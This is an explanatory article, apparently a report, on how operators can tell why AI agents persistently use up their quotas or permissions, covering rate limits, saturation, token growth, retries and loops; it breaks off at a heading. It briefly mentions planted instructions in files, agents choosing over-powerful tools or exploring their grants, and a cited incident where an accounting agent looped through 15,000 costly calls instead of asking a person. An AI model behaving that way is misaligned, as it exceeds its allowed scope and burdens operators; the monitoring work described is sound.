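# Monitoring AI agents that persistently use up their permissions or compute quotas

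## The limits placed on AI agents and what it means to use them up

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls a tool such as a shell, a database or a web service, reads the result, chooses the next call, and stops when it has no more calls to make. The agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, sets limits on it. Permissions determine what the agent may access, such as one repository or one database table. Quotas cap how much it may use, in requests, processor time, memory, money or model tokens (the units of text that the model reads and writes, and for which its provider charges). The agent's ceiling is the point at which a limit blocks or delays anything further. Some agents reach a ceiling and stay there for days, and the operator then has to work out why.

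Suppose a software company runs an agent that reviews changes to its code, on a quota of 10 million model tokens a day, and the agent has used all of it on each of the past seven days. One possible explanation is legitimate heavy load. The company may have just merged two products, which doubled the amount of code to review. Another is a malfunction, meaning a fault with no bad intent behind it. For example, a testing tool may return the same error every time while the agent keeps calling it. A third is pressure, which here means that the agent's tasks don't fit within its limits or keep failing for other reasons. The operator may have asked for a review of the entire codebase every evening, which takes more than 10 million tokens, so unfinished work piles up. The last is misuse, meaning use for purposes the operator did not approve. An employee may be running private work through the agent,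 an outsider may have planted instructions in a file it reads, or the agent may have started doing something nobody asked for.

In all four cases the bill shows 70 million tokens, but the remedies differ: more quota, a repaired tool, a different task, or a revoked credential. An operator who guesses wrong and raises the quota pays for a longer loop or for more activity by an intruder. One cause can also lead to another. In a heavy week the agent's requests are refused, and a badly written retry routine can turn those refusals into a malfunction.

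### Kinds of limit

Rate limits cap consumption per unit of time. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a reference page for Claude customers, gives the limits for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Start tier as 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. These limits apply to the whole organisation, so one agent's requests can be refused because other agents have used up the allowance. Input that the model re-reads from a cache does not count towards the limit, so the quota figure can understate how much text an agent processed. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, an organisation with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million.

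A concurrency cap limits how much work can be in progress at once, regardless of how quickly it arrived. On the same tier, Anthropic lets a customer have up to 200,000 batch requests in the processing queue, and each one counts toward the cap until the model has processed it.

Cumulative budgets cap total use. The Start tier allows $500 of spending per calendar month, after which the service refuses all requests until the first of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit sooner. Operators can also set a budget for a single run. In Docker's agent software, a run that exceeds its budget ends permanently, and the log records the cap and the amount used. In the documentation's example, the cap is $0.0300 and the amount used is $0.0312, so a run may slightly exceed its cap. Anthropic lets an operator set a budget for a hosted agent session only when creating it, so a session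 that starts without one remains uncapped.

Rate limits and spend caps are easy to confuse because both can produce the same refusal code, HTTP status 429. For a rate limit, the response usually includes a header with the number of seconds to wait. When an organisation has reached its tier's monthly spend cap, the response lacks that header and includes a separate error code that identifies the cause. Software that checks only for status 429 will keep retrying even if the cap won't reset for weeks.

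The operating system enforces processor and memory caps. Linux does this through control groups, or cgroups, which hold a set of processes to a shared allowance. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two memory thresholds. Above `memory.high`, the kernel throttles the processes and reclaims memory from them, and above `memory.max`, it kills processes. Killing is a wasteful way to enforce a limit on an agent because the context the model has built up over the session is also lost.

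A step cap limits the number of rounds in the agent's loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing tests. It runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one and runs the tests again. A cap of two rounds would end the run just before the edit. A time cap ends the run after a set amount of time. In Anthropic's toolkit, neither the step cap nor the money cap has a default value, so if the operator sets nothing, the loop runs until the model stops on its own.

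Another kind of limit is the permission grant, the set of permissions an agent holds. A read-only agent, for example, may get tools for opening and searching files but no shell. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that a system should authorise each tool call as it is made, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. They also point out that existing mechanisms do not limit the combined effect of a series of individually permitted calls. An agent with permission to read customer records can read 50,000 of them without being refused, unless a quota stops it.

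### The token bucket

Many rate limits, including Anthropic's, use the token bucket algorithm. Its "tokens" are unrelated to model tokens, so they are called "units" here. The bucket holds at most *B* units and refills at a steady rate of *r* units a second until it is full. Each request takes one unit out, though some systems take more for larger requests. If the bucket holds too few units, the system can delay the request, drop it, or let it through with a mark that lowers its priority, according to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook.

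Whatever the sender does, the amount *N*(*t*) that passes within *t* seconds obeys

*N*(*t*) ≤ *B* + *rt*

A request can only spend units that are already in the bucket. The bucket held at most *B* units at the start, and refilling has added at most *rt* since.

AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* gives real values for Amazon's service for running containers. For requests that read the state of a cluster, *B* is 50 and *r* is 20 a second. A caller can send 50 requests at once and empty the bucket. If it then sends nothing, the bucket is full again after 2.5 seconds. If it keeps sending, it gets 20 requests a second and the bucket never refills. Over the first ten seconds the bound is 50 + 200 = 250 requests. Over an hour it is 72,050, of which the initial burst is less than 0.1%. So the capacity *B* matters for spikes but has almost no effect on an agent that has been at its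 ceiling for days, which gets *r* however many requests it sends.

The code-review agent's quota, by contrast, resets in full every midnight, and nothing prevents the agent from using all of it by early morning.

### Utilisation, saturation and hidden demand

*The USE Method*, Gregg's checklist for finding bottlenecks in computer systems, separates utilisation from saturation. Utilisation here means the share of a quota or grant in use. Saturation is the extent to which there is more work than the resource can take, so that work queues or is refused. Operators often treat "at 100%" as a complete description, but it leaves out saturation, which is the more useful measure. Gregg developed the method for hardware but also applies it to software limits such as cgroup caps.

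Full utilisation and saturation do not always appear together in monitoring figures. An agent that has emptied the ECS bucket and then sends exactly 20 requests a second has a utilisation of 100% but no saturation, since every request succeeds. Gregg describes a customer whose processors were saturated although monitoring never showed them above 80%, because the tool displayed five-minute averages and the processors hit 100% for seconds at a time. Rate limits can have the same effect. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so an agent that sends ten requests at once can have some refused even if it sends no others that minute and so uses only a sixth of its allowance.

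Hidden demand is how much more an agent would have used if it had no limit. The ECS limit allows a sustained rate of 20 requests a second. If one agent sends 20.2 requests a second (101% of the limit) and another sends 100 (500%), both get 20, and a record of successful calls shows both at a constant 100%. Their refusal rates differ, with about 1% of the first agent's requests refused and 80% of the second's.

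The time at which a daily quota runs out also indicates how far demand exceeds it. If the code-review agent works at an even pace and needs 101% of its 10 million tokens, the quota runs out at about a quarter to midnight. If it needs 500%, the quota runs out before five in the morning. The agent uses 10 million tokens that day in both cases, so the daily total doesn't distinguish them.

Refusal counts and early exhaustion are both inexact measures of demand. An agent that retries one task five times generates five refusals, while one that waits in a queue generates none. Early exhaustion may only mean that the work arrives in the morning. The direct way to learn how much an agent would use is to remove the limit temporarily and measure, as Zheng and colleagues did when they ran 144 software-engineering tasks in containers with no resource limits. In their most extreme case, memory averaged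 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB in a burst that subsided within seconds. With a hard cap of 1 GB, the record would have shown that the process died, but not that it would have used about 3 GB more. Removing the limit is reasonable on a test machine, but less so when misuse is a possible cause.

### How permissions run out

A quota shrinks as the agent uses it, but a permission doesn't. An agent that may read a repository can read it a thousand times and still have the same permission. An agent can therefore reach the limit of its permissions while using almost none of them, because it needs one operation it hasn't been granted and its other permissions can't substitute for it. Waiting doesn't help either, since permissions don't replenish over time. An agent that lacks write permission can't write until someone changes its permissions.

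*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes making permissions work more like compute. An agent would hold a few permissions at all times and lease others for limited periods. Each minute of a lease would draw on a budget that refills as a token bucket, and more powerful permissions would use up the budget faster. Requests that the budget could not cover would go to the owner, the person who answers for the agent and its task. The paper illustrates the design with a simulation but leaves open whether agents would respond to the different rates. For the grants that operators issue now, a single utilisation figure is not enough, and three measures together work better.

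Breadth is the number of permissions an agent used divided by the number it held. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of credential. The credential gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The assistant needs two of them to summarise the open issues in one repository, so its breadth is 2/40, or 5%. But Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as an operation on a particular resource, and the credential works in every repository the user can reach. With the 50 repositories in their example, the denominator is nearer 2,000 and breadth falls to 0.1%. Operators can therefore compare breadth between agents only if they count permissions the same way for all of them. Breadth is usually low (1% in one vendor's study of cloud accounts cited in the paper), so a sudden rise is worth investigating. An agent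 that starts trying everything it holds either has received a new kind of task or is exploring.

Height is how often the agent chooses the most powerful permission it has. If 90 of 100 calls read, 8 write and 2 change settings or access rights, height is 2%. To count writes as well, an operator can use the weights that Parkinson and colleagues suggest, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and take the average per call, which here is 1.32. Height has to be judged against the task, because an agent whose job is to manage accounts ought to score high. A high score is worrying when a weaker tool would have been enough, which is called over-privilege. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a stronger tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Those agents were not under attack, so a high score by itself is weak evidence of misuse.

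Contact with the boundary counts refused attempts and requests for more authority. It comes closest to measuring saturation for permissions, and it detects an agent that uses two harmless permissions and repeatedly requests a third, which breadth and height miss. Anthropic notes that when its toolkit denies a tool, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal may therefore lead to a series of attempts by other routes, which a monitor will miss if it counts only repeats of the identical call.

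How the count treats time matters a good deal. In the pricing scheme of Parkinson and colleagues each earlier request, granted or refused, makes the next one dearer, with a weight that halves every *T* minutes:

weight of past requests = Σ 2^(−*a*/*T*), where *a* is the age of each request in minutes

With *T* at 30, ten refusals within a minute count for almost 10 at first and less than 0.1 after three and a half hours. An agent that meets one refusal every half-hour never scores above 2. The formula suits its purpose of penalizing bursts, but it would rank a week of steady refusals at that rate below ten refusals in a single minute.

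### What "persistent" adds to a spike

For short periods, the operating system already distinguishes brief stalls from persistent ones. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Linux reports the share of time in which at least some tasks have stalled waiting for processor, memory or disk access, averaged over 10, 60 and 300 seconds. A two-second stall takes up a fifth of the shortest window and less than one per cent of the longest. If the stalling continues, all three figures rise. The kernel keeps the same figures for each cgroup, so an operator who runs every agent in its own container can read them for each agent. Even five minutes is far too short for the code-review agent, whose natural window is a day because its quota resets daily.

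Persistently using up a quota rules out temporary causes, such as a busy hour, a burst of requests that used up a short-term allowance, or a brief service outage. It also gives demand above the quota, which usage figures don't show, time to accumulate. If the quota is 10 million tokens a day and unfinished work stays in the queue, an agent that needs 101% of its quota is 0.7 million tokens behind after a week. An agent that needs 500% is 280 million behind, or four weeks of quota.

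However, a ceiling spreads a spike in demand over a longer period, so a single large job can look like sustained demand. A job of 70 million tokens, submitted on a Monday morning, keeps the code-review agent at 100% for seven days, and its usage record matches that of an agent that receives new work every day. Telling the two apart requires data on when work arrived, which the usage record does not contain.

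Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule for permissions. If an agent has leased the same permission in at least a set share of its last *n* tasks, the system suggests to the owner that the agent hold it permanently. The same kind of rule works for quotas if it counts resets instead of tasks, for example by checking whether the agent reached its ceiling on each of the last seven days. Counting by task or reset, rather than by refusal, means that a single loop that produces 10,000 refusals in one afternoon counts only once. Parkinson and colleagues add that recurring use shows the agent's work needs the permission, but the owner must still judge whether holding it permanently is safe. Quotas require the same judgment, and recurring use of a quota may not even show need, since a loop that restarts every midnight recurs as reliably as legitimate work.

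## How much legitimate agents use

An operator needs a statistical baseline of normal use to tell whether a week of use at the limit is unusual. The most detailed public measurements come from benchmarks, mostly ones in which coding agents fix known bugs in open-source software. Each task takes minutes, whereas the agents that worry operators run for days. The patterns in benchmark results apply to these longer runs better than the absolute numbers do, since the numbers depend on the model, the task and the surrounding software.

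### Processor time and memory

Zheng and colleagues measured 144 uncapped runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of these, 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs on Anthropic's servers, and 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local graphics processor.

The agents left the processor mostly idle, using on average 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM on a 24-core machine. The model's reasoning took 40–45% of a task's duration, starting the container and the agent took 31–48%, and tool calls took the remaining 13–24%. Processor use could briefly exceed a full core during tool calls. A coding agent of this kind that keeps a core busy for hours is behaving unusually, unless the operator is counting many agents together.

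Memory use came in short bursts. The agent's own software occupied about 185 MB throughout, and a tool call could push the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. The most extreme run peaked at 15.4 times its average. The increase depended on the command. Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, while the largest 5% of test runs with Haiku added 518 MB or more. Peak memory varied 20-fold between tasks, from 197 MB to 4 GB, and had almost no correlation with the number of rounds in a run (below 0.11).

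A monitor that takes one reading a minute will miss most of these peaks, just as five-minute averages can hide a saturated processor. Memory use that stays near the cap for hours doesn't fit this pattern of short peaks. One innocent explanation is that repeated test runs don't always release the memory they used. In the worst case, Zheng and colleagues found 502 MB still held.

Legitimate agents also repeat commands often. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command in at least three consecutive shell calls. These repeats took 7.4% of execution time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM, and one agent ran a test 56 times in a row. Zheng and colleagues call these retry loops, but an agent that corrects its code between tests can produce the same sequence, because Claude Code edits files with a separate tool. An alert for three identical commands in a row would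 go off on most tasks, so repetition alone isn't enough to identify a fault.

### Differences between kinds of agent

A baseline from coding agents may be badly wrong for other work. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared document-retrieval agents, which answer questions from a local collection, with web-search and coding agents, all running Gemini 3 Flash. Average processor use was 86% for document retrieval, 14% for web search and 22% for coding. (These appear to be shares of one core, since the retrieval agents peaked at between one and two cores.) The retrieval agents kept the processor busy by searching a local index, while the web agents spent about half their time waiting for outside services.

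Memory differed even more. The retrieval agents held up to 98 GB on average because the whole index stayed loaded, and their peaks were within 1% of that. An operator should expect such an agent to use a constant amount of memory near a ceiling. The web agents held about 13 GB, also steadily. The coding agents' tools averaged between 2 and 73 MB, with peaks two to four times higher. These figures are lower than the 185 MB floor and 15-fold peak that Zheng and colleagues found, but Choi and colleagues measured only the containers in which tools ran, without the agent's own software, and they report averages for each benchmark instead of the single most extreme run.

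Choi and colleagues also increased the load from 0.5 to 6 requests a second, replaying recorded model outputs so that the agents made the same tool calls each time. The retrieval agents used all the available processor capacity at one request a second. Agents fixing bugs in large codebases reached that limit at two requests a second, and agents solving short programming puzzles never reached it. Agents on another coding benchmark, BigCodeBench, were already writing about 200 MB a second to disk at the lowest load, close to the measured maximum of 207. Agents doing assigned work can therefore reach a hardware limit under a modest load without any fault or intrusion, and an operator who monitors only the processor may miss it.

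Switching models can change the baseline even if the work stays the same. The container running the bug-fixing agents had two cores and hit its processor limit in 78% of scheduling periods. When Choi and colleagues tripled the model's response time, the share fell to 41%, because tool calls from different requests overlapped less. Switching to a faster model should have the opposite effect, so the old baseline would no longer be a valid comparison.

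### Why token use grows so quickly

An agent sends its accumulated history to the model at every step, so early tokens count toward its consumption repeatedly. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calculates this exactly. A stretch of *n* model calls that starts with an input of *L* tokens consumes *nL* + *b* tokens, where *b* covers everything beyond rereading the starting input. If the stretch lengthens the history by *g* tokens and another *m* calls follow, those calls consume *mg* more tokens, because each one rereads the extra *g* tokens.

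If every call lengthens the history by the same *g* tokens, the input for *n* calls adds up to

*nL* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Suppose an agent's software keeps the full history, the first input is 10,000 tokens, and each call adds 2,000. Twenty calls then use 580,000 input tokens in total, and forty use 1.96 million, or 3.4 times as many. An agent that takes a few wrong turns can therefore use far more tokens than one that doesn't, even if nothing has malfunctioned.

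Token use in chat products is no guide to token use by agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. They found that an agent's task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more, on average, than the one that used the fewest. One such problem would use up most of a daily quota of 10 million tokens.

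Human difficulty ratings explain only part of the variation in token use. Of the problems that software developers expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% needed more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. Token use also varied by model, with Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaging over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems.

Measuring a run in tokens can also give a different result from measuring it in money. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost across 2,700 runs of Kimi K3, because 96.3% of the input came from a cheap cache. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cached input made up the largest share of both tokens and cost. An agent may therefore reach its token cap while still far from its spending cap, or the reverse, depending on prices and on whether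 the quota counts cached input.

### How much two runs of the same task differ

Bai and colleagues write that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task, and that the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal gives a spread of 1.34. These numbers measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The factor of 30 is a maximum from a study with 16,000 runs. It appears in the paper's abstract and introduction without a breakdown by model or problem. The factor of two is an average. For each model and problem, Bai and colleagues divided the cost of the most expensive of the four runs by the cost of the cheapest, then averaged these ratios over the 500 problems.

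Smékal's 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run lies from the middle. He repeated each combination of task, instructions and reasoning effort 15 times and took the median spread across the combinations. If usage follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), about two-thirds of runs fall between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and that amount multiplied by 1.34. For a task that typically needs a million tokens, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.34 million.

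A short calculation brings the two everyday figures together. The highest and lowest of four draws from a bell curve lie about 2.06 standard deviations apart on average. On a logarithmic scale with a spread of 1.34, this corresponds to a ratio of

1.34^2.06 ≈ 1.8

which is close to the twofold difference that Bai and colleagues found. With 15 runs instead of four the expected ratio would be about 2.8, so a ratio between extremes means little unless one knows how many runs it covers.

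The same curve cannot produce a factor of 30, which would put the two runs almost 12 standard deviations apart. Either a few runs went badly astray or stopped early, or some combinations of model and problem vary much more than the ones Smékal chose, and both seem plausible. Kimi K3 nearly always solved his five tasks (four of them at least 98% of the time), and Bai and colleagues found that consumption varied more between runs on problems that used more. The 1.34 is probably too low for hard tasks. Ouyang and colleagues, who collected 11,712 runs with models that include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, report that consumption on the same task can still vary more than tenfold.

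When an agent does many tasks a day, these differences largely cancel out in the daily total. Suppose the code-review agent carries out 100 independent reviews of similar size. With a spread of 1.34, chance differences between runs would shift the daily total by only about 3%. If the reviews also vary in size, with a standard deviation as large as the mean, the shift would be nearer 10%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a daily total that doubles and stays there, though it is much more plausible for an agent that does a single large task each day.

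Changes to an agent's settings or instructions can easily double its use. In Smékal's experiment, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the average cost of a run from $0.117 to $0.561, almost five times as much. Replacing a full task description with a short statement of the user's goal raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task. Before treating a jump in use as suspicious, an operator should check whether somebody changed a setting or shortened the instructions.

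### More tokens, better work?

Heavier use does not reliably produce better results. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost and compared the success rates at each rank. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents were more likely to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

This doesn't prove that a tighter quota would do no harm. A run may be expensive because the agent was already struggling, and stopping it would save money without producing a solution. But an agent can use many tokens on assigned work and have little to show for it, so low output per token is weak evidence of misuse. All eight models failed on 100 of the problems, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

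Agents are also poor at predicting what they will need. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run tests, then asked it to estimate its token use without attempting the repair. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task. A quota based on an agent's own estimate is likely to be too small, so the agent would reach it just by doing what the operator asked.

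Measuring a task's cost works better than asking for an estimate. Smékal tried to predict the cost of a new task from four others and was typically off by 161%. One trial run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%. Even then, he had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to get a budget that covered the actual cost in 90% of the configurations he tested.

Forecasts of token use also improve as the agent works. For GPT-5.4 on software problems, the method of Ouyang and colleagues had an average error of 144,000 tokens before the start and 80,000 once it could use the completed calls. Before the start, it was on average slightly worse than the best rival method, so its advantage came from using those calls. Operators who set budgets can also revise the expected total as calls finish, which can warn them before the agent reaches its limit.

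### How much of their permissions agents use

Published figures on permissions mostly concern cloud accounts and automated scripts, which are at best a rough stand-in for AI agents. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments, found that accounts use 1% of their permissions. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* put the share at 2% of 51,000 permissions. Microsoft was selling a product for managing permissions at the time, so it had an interest in showing a large gap between permissions granted and permissions used.

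The 1% figure may also understate how much active accounts use, because more than 60% of the accounts had used no permissions at all for 90 days. If the 1% is an average over every account, the active ones used about 2.5% or a little more. The closest match to an agent is what Microsoft calls a workload identity, an account that belongs to a program, container or script. Over 80% of these were inactive, and as a group they used less than 5% of their permissions. On the same assumption, the active ones could have averaged as much as 25%, in which case an operator who takes 1% as normal would find almost any working agent suspicious.

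Another often-repeated figure, that 99.8% of 447,238 GitHub workflows had too much authority, measures how many kept GitHub's default permissions, not how much of their authority they used. A GitHub workflow is a script that runs automatically when, for example, somebody changes the code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) checked whether each workflow's settings restricted what it could do. At that time GitHub gave every workflow permission to write to its repository by default, and only about 900 workflows changed any permissions.

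So the figure counts permissions that developers left in place, whether or not the workflows used them. Some workflows certainly needed write access. Koishybayev and colleagues found their repositories through the public activity of GitHub's automation account, a method that favours workflows that make changes. The figure is also old, since the activity dates from 2019 to July 2021. Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* found that, in a later sample of 18,938 workflows from popular, active repositories, the share with no explicit permissions fell from 84.7% in 2022 to 74.9% in 2024. Only 9.5% set permissions separately for each job, as GitHub recommends.

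Despite their faults, these studies all find that people grant permissions broadly and seldom trim them. The share of its permissions that an agent normally uses therefore depends on how broad the operator made the grant. The coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe has a broad credential and uses 5% of its tools to summarise a repository's issues, so an agent that suddenly used 95% would deserve a closer look. But the same assistant doing the same work uses 100% if its credential was made for this one task.

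An alert at 90% of permissions used would therefore miss most trouble under the broad credential and go off every time under the narrow one. For task-sized grants, refused attempts are more informative, but they can also have an innocent explanation. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an estimate of the authority a task needs can be too narrow, and that the assistant's next task might be to repair a failing build, which would require writing code. A grant that suited one task may therefore produce refusals on the next.

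### Incentives to use up an allowance

Customers on a flat monthly subscription have a reason to use as much as they can, because extra tokens cost them nothing until they reach the cap. Bai and colleagues argue that flat prices suit chat products because a typical user's consumption is predictable and limited, but that this isn't true of agents, which can use a large number of tokens even on a simple problem. A provider that sells agents at a flat price therefore needs a cap to limit its heaviest users, and a customer who reaches that cap every week may just be getting full value from the subscription.

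Allowances that expire also give people a reason to use up whatever is left. Parkinson and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which employees spent a periodic budget on permissions. Its designers worried that employees would spend the remainder just before the period ended. With a quota, this would appear as a burst of activity just before the reset, whereas an agent with too much work tends to run out early. Parkinson and colleagues expect such tactics to disappear when an agent makes the spending decisions, but the person who assigns its tasks still has the same reason to use up the remainder.

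An employer that rewarded staff for using more tokens would encourage the same behaviour, and the results on cost and success suggest that it would be rewarding activity more than finished work. Tasks assigned mainly to use up an allowance fall between legitimate heavy use and misuse. Which they are depends on the operator's rules, so nobody can tell from the usage record alone.

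## How queues, retries and loops fill a quota

An agent can reach its quota and stay there for days even if nobody has tampered with it or given it unusual work. Ordinary queueing can bring it close to the quota, and retries and loops can then keep it there.

### Waiting in a queue

Suppose tasks arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a second, and an agent works through them one at a time, finishing *μ* a second on average when busy. The mean time *T* that a task spends in the system, including both waiting and work, is

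*T* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

If tasks take one second on average, *T* is 2 seconds at 50% utilisation, 5 seconds at 80% and 20 seconds at 95%.

The formula follows from counting the tasks ahead of a new arrival. If *N* tasks are ahead of it on average, and each takes 1/*μ* seconds, the new task finishes after *T* = (*N* + 1)/*μ* seconds. During that time, *λT* more tasks arrive behind it. In a steady system this is also the average number present, so *N* = *λT*. Substituting gives *T* = (*λT* + 1)/*μ*, which rearranges to the formula.

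This calculation assumes that tasks arrive independently, that nobody gives up waiting, and that *λ* stays below *μ* long enough for the queue to settle. It also assumes exponentially distributed task lengths, with many short tasks and a few long ones. If every task took exactly one second, the mean time at 95% would be 10.5 seconds instead of 20. The mean time would be longer if task lengths varied more than exponential ones do, and shorter if the agent worked on several tasks at once. A real agent's exact figures will therefore differ, but its mean time will still rise steeply near 100%.

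High utilisation also slows recovery. Suppose a tool fails for an hour while tasks keep arriving. At 50% utilisation, half an hour of work piles up, and the agent clears it in an hour using the half of its capacity that is free. At 95% it needs 19 hours, and at 99% it needs 99 hours, or just over four days. The agent runs at its ceiling all that time, although new work never exceeded its normal capacity. A brief outage can therefore explain several days at a ceiling if the agent already had almost no spare capacity.

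### Retries

Most software that calls a remote service tries again after a failure. Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the software retries up to *n* times. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*n* = (1 − *p*^(*n*+1))/(1 − *p*)

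With three retries, each request averages 1.9 attempts at *p* = 0.5 and 3.4 at *p* = 0.9. The retries are worth having at *p* = 0.5, since 94% of requests eventually succeed. At *p* = 0.9, the service receives more than three times the traffic and two-thirds of requests still fail.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If an agent, the tool it calls and the library that sends the tool's requests each make up to four attempts, one task can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

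At a ceiling, failures are no longer independent of the retries, because each retry competes for the same allowance as new work. Suppose new requests arrive at a rate *D*, the limit lets through a lower rate *C*, and refusals fall on attempts at random without using up any quota. The share of requests that fail every attempt is then 1 − *C*/*D*, and since that share also equals *p*^(*n*+1),

*p*^(*n*+1) = 1 − *C*/*D*

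In the first section, two agents each had a limit of 20 requests a second, and 1% of one agent's requests and 80% of the other's were refused. If both agents retry each refused request up to three times, the first sends about 29 attempts a second, of which 32% are refused, and the second sends about 369, of which 95% are refused. Each agent still gets 20 requests a second through. An agent that needs 1% more than its quota can therefore look badly overloaded to an operator who counts refusals.

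Hitting one limit can also use up another. When a database refuses a call, the agent makes another model call to process the refusal and choose its next step, and that call reprocesses the whole history. A rate limit on the database can therefore lead an agent to use its entire token quota without finishing any work.

Timeouts can keep a system full even after the demand that filled it has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. Suppose the one-second tasks arrive at 80% of capacity, and the software that submits them waits 30 seconds for an answer before resubmitting a task, up to three times, while the old copies stay in the queue. Normally only about one task in 400 takes that long. But if a surge leaves well over 30 seconds of work in the queue, every task times out and the agent receives four copies of each. New work would then have to fall below 25% of capacity before the queue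 could shrink, even though the system ran well at 80% before the surge.

### Backoff with random delay

The usual remedy is backoff, in which software waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Doubling the wait reduces the number of attempts, but many agents can still retry at the same moment.

Suppose 100 agents share the ECS limit from the first section, whose bucket refills at 20 units a second. The bucket is empty, and the service refuses one request from each agent at the same time. One second later, all 100 try again, and 20 succeed. Two seconds after that, the other 80 try again, and 40 succeed. The last 40 try again four seconds later, and all succeed. The 100 requests took 220 retries, 120 of which the service refused.

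If each agent had instead waited a random time between zero and eight seconds, about 12.5 retries would have arrived each second. That is below the refill rate, so nearly all would have succeeded on the first retry.

Backoff only delays requests. If agents need more than their quota allows on average, the quota stays full and the work waits in a queue. Backoff also doesn't control what the model does next. After its last attempt, the software passes the error to the model. If the model calls the tool again, the waiting times restart from one second.

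### Reasoning loops

In a reasoning loop, the model itself chooses each repeat. It reads an error, changes something that makes no difference, and calls the tool again. Because the calls vary slightly, software that looks for identical requests may miss the repeats. Coding agents also have legitimate reasons to rerun tests, but in a loop, nothing that could affect the result changes between calls.

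Each turn in a long loop costs more as the history grows. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, in which a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises evenly, a 100-turn session costs about $25, and 20 such sessions cost about $500. Limits on individual requests don't prevent this, because each request stays within them.

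An accounting agent at a financial-services company made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software) in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises it as an example of damage without an attacker.

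*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how the loop began. The agent was reconciling anomalies in a ledger when it came across a corrupted null value (a field without usable content), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It then tried one correction after another instead of stopping or asking a person. Churchill's account is second-hand, and he writes for a company that runs its own agents. Help Net Security's shorter summary mentions neither the null value nor the tool, so there is less evidence for the trigger than for the bill.

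The totals imply more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 per call. An agent that waited for a language model's answer before making its next call would struggle to reach that rate, so many of the calls probably ran at the same time. This fits Churchill's description of each attempt setting off another burst of paid calls.

Churchill attributes the disrupted transactions to the agent's permission to write to the company's billing databases. He thinks the agent only needed to read ledgers and perhaps propose changes. His explanation is plausible, but the agent's calls could also have caused the disruption by using up a rate limit shared with other software.

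The loop would have used up a budget of $500 a day in about 36 seconds. If the agent had then restarted every morning with the same record still unprocessed, the bill would have shown 100% of the budget used every day. At that rate, the agent would have taken 100 days to spend what the loop actually spent in less than an hour.

Loops can also branch. SC Media describes a simulation by the security vendor Forcepoint in which a research agent followed up every related topic that a source suggested, and each result suggested more. The agent made 500 tool calls before reaching the demonstration's cap. Forcepoint designed the source to imitate an attack, but an ordinary website that keeps generating links could have a similar effect. An agent that follows three suggestions from every result makes 363 calls to cover five levels of suggestions and 1,092 to cover six.

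A badly configured automation or a long session can cause runaway use without an attacker, according to the security vendor Forcepoint, as reported in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* It is unclear how often this happens. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a count of incidents by the security vendor Cyera, lists runaway bills and infinite loops under financial harm, a category that also includes losses by trading agents. It gives the number of incidents in this category as 10 in a chart and 19 in the text.

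### The DN42 bill

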